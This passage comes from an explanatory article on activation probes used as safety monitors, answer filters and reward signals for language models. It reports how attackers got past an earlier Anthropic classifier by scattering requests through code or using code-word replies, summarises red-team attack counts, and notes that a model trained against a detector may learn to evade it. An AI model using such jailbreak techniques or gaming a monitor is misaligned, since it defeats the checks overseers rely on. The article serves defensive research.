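The gains over the linear probe were at most 1.4 points, smaller than the drop between data sources. All of these probes scored between 95 and 98 on validation prompts taken from the training set. For Qwen3-30B, the fifth-degree probe gained 1.9 points on validation prompts and almost nothing on test prompts, so the extra terms mainly improved the fit to the training data.

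On Gemma-3-27B, stopping early often did as well as computing every term, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. This saves little computation overall, because the complete probe needs under 3 million operations for a whole prompt, while the language model needs 54 billion for each token. Stopping early would matter more if the monitor scored every token or if its last step called another language model.

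### Probes in deployed systems

By early 2026, Google and Anthropic had both reported using probes on real traffic. The Gemini team says its findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, but its paper gives no error rates from that deployment.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system designed to keep a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a piece of code, or by having the model reply in harmless-looking code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. The new system therefore judges each reply together with its prompt.

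A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe's score with that of a separate fine-tuned classifier. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the first stage passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

These probes must score a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to the whole exchange. If training treated every token of a harmful exchange as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to avoid such errors, and both proved crucial in their tests. They averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm. With a window of three, raw scores of −3, 5 and −2 average to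 0, while 4, 5 and 3 average to 4. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so the probe can score the beginning of an exchange as harmless until the harm appears.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the system from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* on one month of production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this shadow deployment, the classifiers scored real conversations but did not block them. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system, and added about 1% to computation.

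Using two stages makes this low rate possible. In a million exchanges, the first stage would pass on about 55,000, which is far too many to refuse, and the second would flag about 500 of those. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be false alarms. Nobody knows what share of harmful exchanges the system caught, because measuring that would require finding the ones it missed.

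The probe also improved the second stage's accuracy. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, probes were competitive with small fine-tuned classifiers, and combining the two worked better than either alone. As in McKenzie and colleagues' cascades, the two kinds of detector apparently make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep a fine-tuned classifier even if a probe matches its accuracy.

Tests on fixed data do not establish how well a monitor will withstand people who adapt to it, so Anthropic also invited people to attack each version of its system. It counted an attack as high-risk if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

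| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, no probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The version with probes has the lowest rate, but it also had the fewest attempts. If its true rate were the same as that of the two-stage system without probes, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be nearly even. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests. The result is therefore weak evidence that probes made the system harder to attack, but better evidence that replacing the first-stage language model with a probe did not greatly weaken it. The new system needed only an eighth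 of the computation.

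## Using the score to get better answers

A probe doesn't change the assistant's answers, but the company can use the probe's scores to decide which answers customers receive. It can withhold doubtful answers, or sample several answers and send the one with the best score. It can also train the assistant on the scores, which is a form of fine-tuning that uses the probe for some of the grading.

### Withholding doubtful answers

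Suppose 100 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a probe catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It flags 80 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, 170 in all. If the company withholds these, customers see 830 answers, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. However, 170 customers get no answer, and 90 of them would have received a correct one.

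With fine-tuning instead of the probe, every customer gets an answer. If fine-tuning cuts the assistant's errors from 100 to 70, 930 answers are right and 70 are wrong. The probe withholds 170 answers, leaving 810 right and 20 wrong. If a wrong answer is c times as bad as no answer, the total harm is 70c with fine-tuning and 20c + 170 with the probe, so the probe is better when c is above 3.4.

The comparison changes if staff check the flagged answers. At $2 a check and $20 for each wrong answer that reaches a customer, the probe costs $340 in checks and $400 in remaining errors, or $740 in total. Errors alone cost $1,400 after fine-tuning and $2,000 if the company does nothing. If the company fine-tuned the assistant and then trained a new probe on it with the same detection and false-alarm rates, 14 wrong answers would get through and the total would be $578. The engineer would have to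 measure the new probe's rates, though, because the errors that remain after fine-tuning may be harder to detect.

The company could instead send flagged questions to a stronger model. If that model corrects 60 of the 80 wrong answers and replaces 2 of the 90 right ones with wrong ones, there are 42 errors in total. Every customer gets an answer, and the stronger model handles only 17% of the questions.

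Mukherjee and Sitaram tested abstention on judges that compare two answers. They plotted the judge's accuracy as it abstains on more comparisons, starting with the least confident. The area under this curve is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of abstention. They compared the early-verdict probe with the judge's own verdict, using the verdict's margin (how strongly the judge favours one answer) as its confidence. The "gain" columns below show how far each area exceeds the accuracy without abstention, using the verdict averaged over both answer orders.

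| Benchmark | Area, probe | Area, verdict | Gain from abstaining, probe | Gain from abstaining, verdict | Judges for which the probe had the larger area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.921 | 0.744 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 98% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.822 | 0.431 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 100% |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.939 | 0.876 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 74% |
| MT-Bench | 0.823 | 0.780 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 48% |
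| Chatbot Arena | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 32% |
| JudgeBench | 0.555 | 0.567 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 56% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.592 | 0.622 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 22% |

The probe's large leads on LLMBar and RewardBench 2 come mostly from more correct choices rather than better abstention. On LLMBar, 0.30 of the 0.39 lead existed before any abstention. On the other seven benchmarks, abstaining based on the verdict's margin helped about as much as abstaining based on the probe. The margin needs no labels, so it is the sensible first choice unless surface features mislead the judge. They do on LLMBar, where the judge's confident verdicts are slightly worse than its average ones.

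Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried passing doubtful comparisons to people while requiring at least 90% accuracy on the rest. The system could decide every comparison in RewardBench 2 and 88% of those in RewardBench's easy part. On the hard, subjective benchmarks, where nearly every case was doubtful, it passed every comparison to people and so saved them no work.

### Choosing the best of several answers

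The company can have the assistant write several answers and send the one the probe rates most likely to be right, instead of withholding a doubtful answer. This helps only when the assistant is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same question.

Suppose the assistant always answers 850 of the 1,000 questions correctly, always gets 50 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 100. It makes 100 errors on average. With two samples for each of those 100 questions, both are right a quarter of the time and exactly one is right half the time. If the probe picks the right sample in 80% of the cases where only one is right, the chance of sending a right answer is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Errors fall from 100 to 85. Even a perfect probe choosing among four samples would leave about 56 errors, because it can't help with the 50 questions the assistant always gets wrong.

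The probe's AUROC on ordinary test data poorly predicts that 80%, because it mostly compares answers to different questions. A probe that detects only question difficulty can have a high AUROC even though it gives all answers to the same question about the same score. The engineer should therefore test the probe on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.

Each extra answer takes about as much computation to write as the first, although the assistant has to process the question only once. The probe adds almost no computation, so sampling four answers roughly quadruples the computation spent on writing, whereas a fine-tuned assistant still writes one answer.

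*Features as Rewards*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, tests this kind of selection on corrections to single claims instead of whole answers. Gemma-3-12B wrote long factual texts, and probes flagged claims that were probably unsupported. The model then made several attempts to deal with each flagged claim, choosing each time to keep, retract or correct it. The method took the most common of these three actions, and a probe chose the best attempt of that type. For comparison, the researchers had Gemma rate its own attempts from 1 to 10. The next table gives the share of real errors among the flagged claims that the chosen attempt properly corrected or retracted, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search:

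| Attempts per claim | Probe chooses | Gemma's own ratings choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 24% | 20% |
| 32 | 31% | 22% |
| 256 | 34% | 22% |

Both methods used the same vote on the action, so the difference comes from how they chose among attempts of the same type. Choosing by the probe's score worked better than choosing by the model's written ratings, but the gains from adding attempts shrank quickly. Going from 32 attempts to 256 took eight times the computation and gained only 4 points.

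With more attempts, Gemma also changed more of the correct claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. It left 37% of these claims unchanged with one attempt, but fewer than 1% with 256. There was about one such claim per text, compared with about 11 real errors caught.

### Using probe scores as preference labels

A company that wants to change the assistant itself can use a probe to pick the better answer in each pair, then train the assistant on those choices with DPO, which makes the preferred answers more likely. This could require only a small set of human labels. Staff might compare 350 pairs, the engineer would use them to fit a probe to a judge's activations, and the probe could then label thousands more.

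Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs in three ways, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge, and people. They trained a small model on each set and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs as people did:

| Pairs and judge | Size of the trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar adversarial, 7B Qwen judge | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
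| LLMBar adversarial, 7B Qwen judge | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B Qwen judge | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, 9B Gemma judge | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B Qwen judge | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

In the first row, probe labels achieved about 90% of the gain that human labels brought over verdict labels. The difference between probe and human labels is only three of the 80 test pairs. The gain was about half as large with the 3B model, and at most 0.026 on RewardBench 2. A second run of the set-up in the last row found no difference between probe and verdict labels, so Mukherjee and Sitaram count that case as a tie.

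On RewardBench 2, probe labels helped more with smaller training sets than with the full set. With the 3B model, the gain over verdict labels was 0.023 with 128 pairs, 0.029 with 256 or 512, and 0.011 with all 1,387. This is probably because random mistakes in the verdict labels average out in a larger set.

In the first row, the model trained on verdict labels did worse than guessing. It had probably learned a pattern in the judge's mistakes, such as a preference for the longer or more polished answer.

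The models trained on probe labels may also have learned little more than a preference about length, since they did no better than length alone does on these benchmarks (about 0.80 and 0.96). The test measures how a model ranks existing answers, which is weaker evidence than an improvement in the answers it writes.

Human labels gave the best result in every row, so a company that can afford to have people label all its pairs should do so. Otherwise, the engineer should also try DPO on the 350 human labels alone, because adding the probe labels is worthwhile only if it gives a better result.

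### Using a probe as the reward

*Features as Rewards* also uses probes as the grader in reinforcement learning. To get labels for the probes, the researchers had Gemini check about 5 million claims in Gemma's texts. Gemini judged 23% of them to be unsupported. Gemma tried to correct or retract about 60% of the unsupported claims and kept the rest. Gemini graded about 660,000 of these attempts, and 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions.

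Four probes were trained on these labels. One finds where each claim begins and ends, another estimates whether the claim is unsupported, and the other two grade corrections and retractions. All four are more complex than a linear probe. The first is a small four-layer transformer, and the rest are attention probes.

During training, Gemma makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim. An unchanged copy of the original model reads each attempt, and a probe turns the copy's activations into a reward. Because the copy never changes, the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by directly altering the activations the probe reads. The copy also acts as an ordinary judge, and attempts it finds unreadable or vague get no reward or a small penalty. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the method multiplies the reward for retractions by 0.65 to keep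 the model from retracting everything.

The researchers report that the trained model and the probes together reduced unsupported claims by 58%. Their results break down as follows, averaged over three runs:

| Set-up | Unsupported claims per text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, without probes | 15.8 |
| Trained model, with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
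| The same, after subtracting errors it dealt with and adding right claims it wrongly changed | 7.4 |

Training accounts for only 10 of the 58 points. The largest part, 35 points, comes from the model making fewer errors after a correction appears in the text. The original model, with the same probes and insertions but no training, made 31% fewer unsupported claims, so an operator could get about half of the benefit without changing the model's weights. Schopf and colleagues also insert a probe's result into the text to influence what the model writes next.

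Training improved the corrections more than extra sampling did. The trained model properly handled 52% of the caught errors with a single attempt, while the original model properly handled 34% with 256 attempts. Choosing the best of 32 attempts raised the trained model's figure only to 55%.

The 58% figure overstates how much cleaner the text looks to a reader, because each error stays in the text, followed by its correction. The probes also missed 44% of the errors, and the trained model mishandled 42% of those they caught. It changed almost all the correct claims that the probes wrongly flagged, about one per text. In about 3% of texts, a wrong correction near the start derailed the rest. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the test can't reveal mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini. The researchers did check more than 500 examples by hand.

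General ability changed little. The trained model scored 2 points lower than the original on MMLU and within about a point of it on nine other benchmarks. With the probes off, it made as many claims per text as it had before training, so it had not simply become more cautious.

Training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to evade it instead of making fewer errors. Developers therefore need a measure that is not used in training. Here, the grades Gemini gave improved along with the rewards from the probes. The detection probes, which gave no rewards, caught 62% of unsupported claims before training and 61% afterwards.

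The researchers also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. Using the probes to choose among 32 attempts gave a 55% success rate, whether they read the trained model's activations or the original model's. This is a weak test because a single attempt already succeeded 52% of the time, so a worse probe had little room to lower the result.

The probes made the rewards much cheaper. For the first 300 training steps, the researchers estimate a cost of $3,818 for the probes' rewards and $344,064 for Gemini's, counting only Gemini's web searches. That is about a 90-fold difference, but it excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per search request, those labels would have cost about $58,000, making the probes only five or six times cheaper on a first run. Later runs could reuse the probes if they start from the same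 model.

The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma directly on graded data, training it to imitate successful corrections and retractions. With the same probes and insertions and one attempt per claim, this reduced unsupported claims by 39%, compared with about 57% for reinforcement learning. Without the insertions, the reductions were 10% and 31%. The comparison favours the probe rewards, but it relies on a single run of direct fine-tuning and a choice between two learning rates, one of which often produced gibberish.

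### Training on a judge's factuality grades

Developers can also use a judge's grades as the reward, without a probe. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to reason before giving a long factual answer. A system called VeriScore splits each answer into claims and uses a language model to check them against web search results. The reward is

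R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the search results support. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and overall quality.

The first term alone can favour short answers. An answer with 36 supported claims out of 45 gets 36/46 = 0.78, while one with five claims, all supported, gets 5/6 = 0.83. If the judge prefers the longer answer and μ is 0.1, the longer answer scores 0.88 and wins.

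Rewarding detail can lead a model to add irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about an immigration lawyer with one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. The next table compares several ways of training on the grades. It shows how often GPT-4o judged each model's answers to be better than the original model's, averaged over six sets of questions.

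| Training | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating its own best-graded answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then DPO on graded pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, factuality and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
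| The same, factuality and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version rewarded for factuality and detail had the best factuality scores but the worst win rate, so a developer who looked only at factuality would have chosen it. Adding the judge's preference to the reward lowered factuality by less than 2 points compared with rewarding factuality alone, and raised the win rate by 11 points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines its factuality reward with rewards for general quality and format and a penalty for excessive length.

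Training with the reward for factuality and overall quality cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Chen and colleagues do not give a refusal rate in their main results, but the model also made more supported claims, so it can't have improved mainly by declining to answer. Refusals are still a risk with this kind of training, as Yue and Vance found with strict judges.

The effect on general ability is also less certain than for Goodfire's model. The win rate suggests that the answers stayed helpful on factual questions, but the main results don't include tests of other abilities, such as mathematics or coding. Chen and colleagues used different models for grading in training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that their model had just learned one grader's quirks, but they didn't have people check the results.

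Chen and colleagues' judge-graded training halved the unsupported claims in the model's own writing, whereas Goodfire's training reduced them by 10% when the probes were off. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ. Chen and colleagues' model also reasons before it answers, which takes extra computation each time it is used. A likely reason for the gap is that Chen and colleagues rewarded whole answers, while Goodfire rewarded only the repair of flagged claims. Neither study tested a probe as the reward for whole answers.

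Grading with a judge can also cost less than Goodfire's estimate for Gemini. Chen and colleagues used 32 GPUs for their grader and 40 for the training itself, and they cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. At that speed, grading takes a substantial share of the hardware but doesn't make the training impractical.
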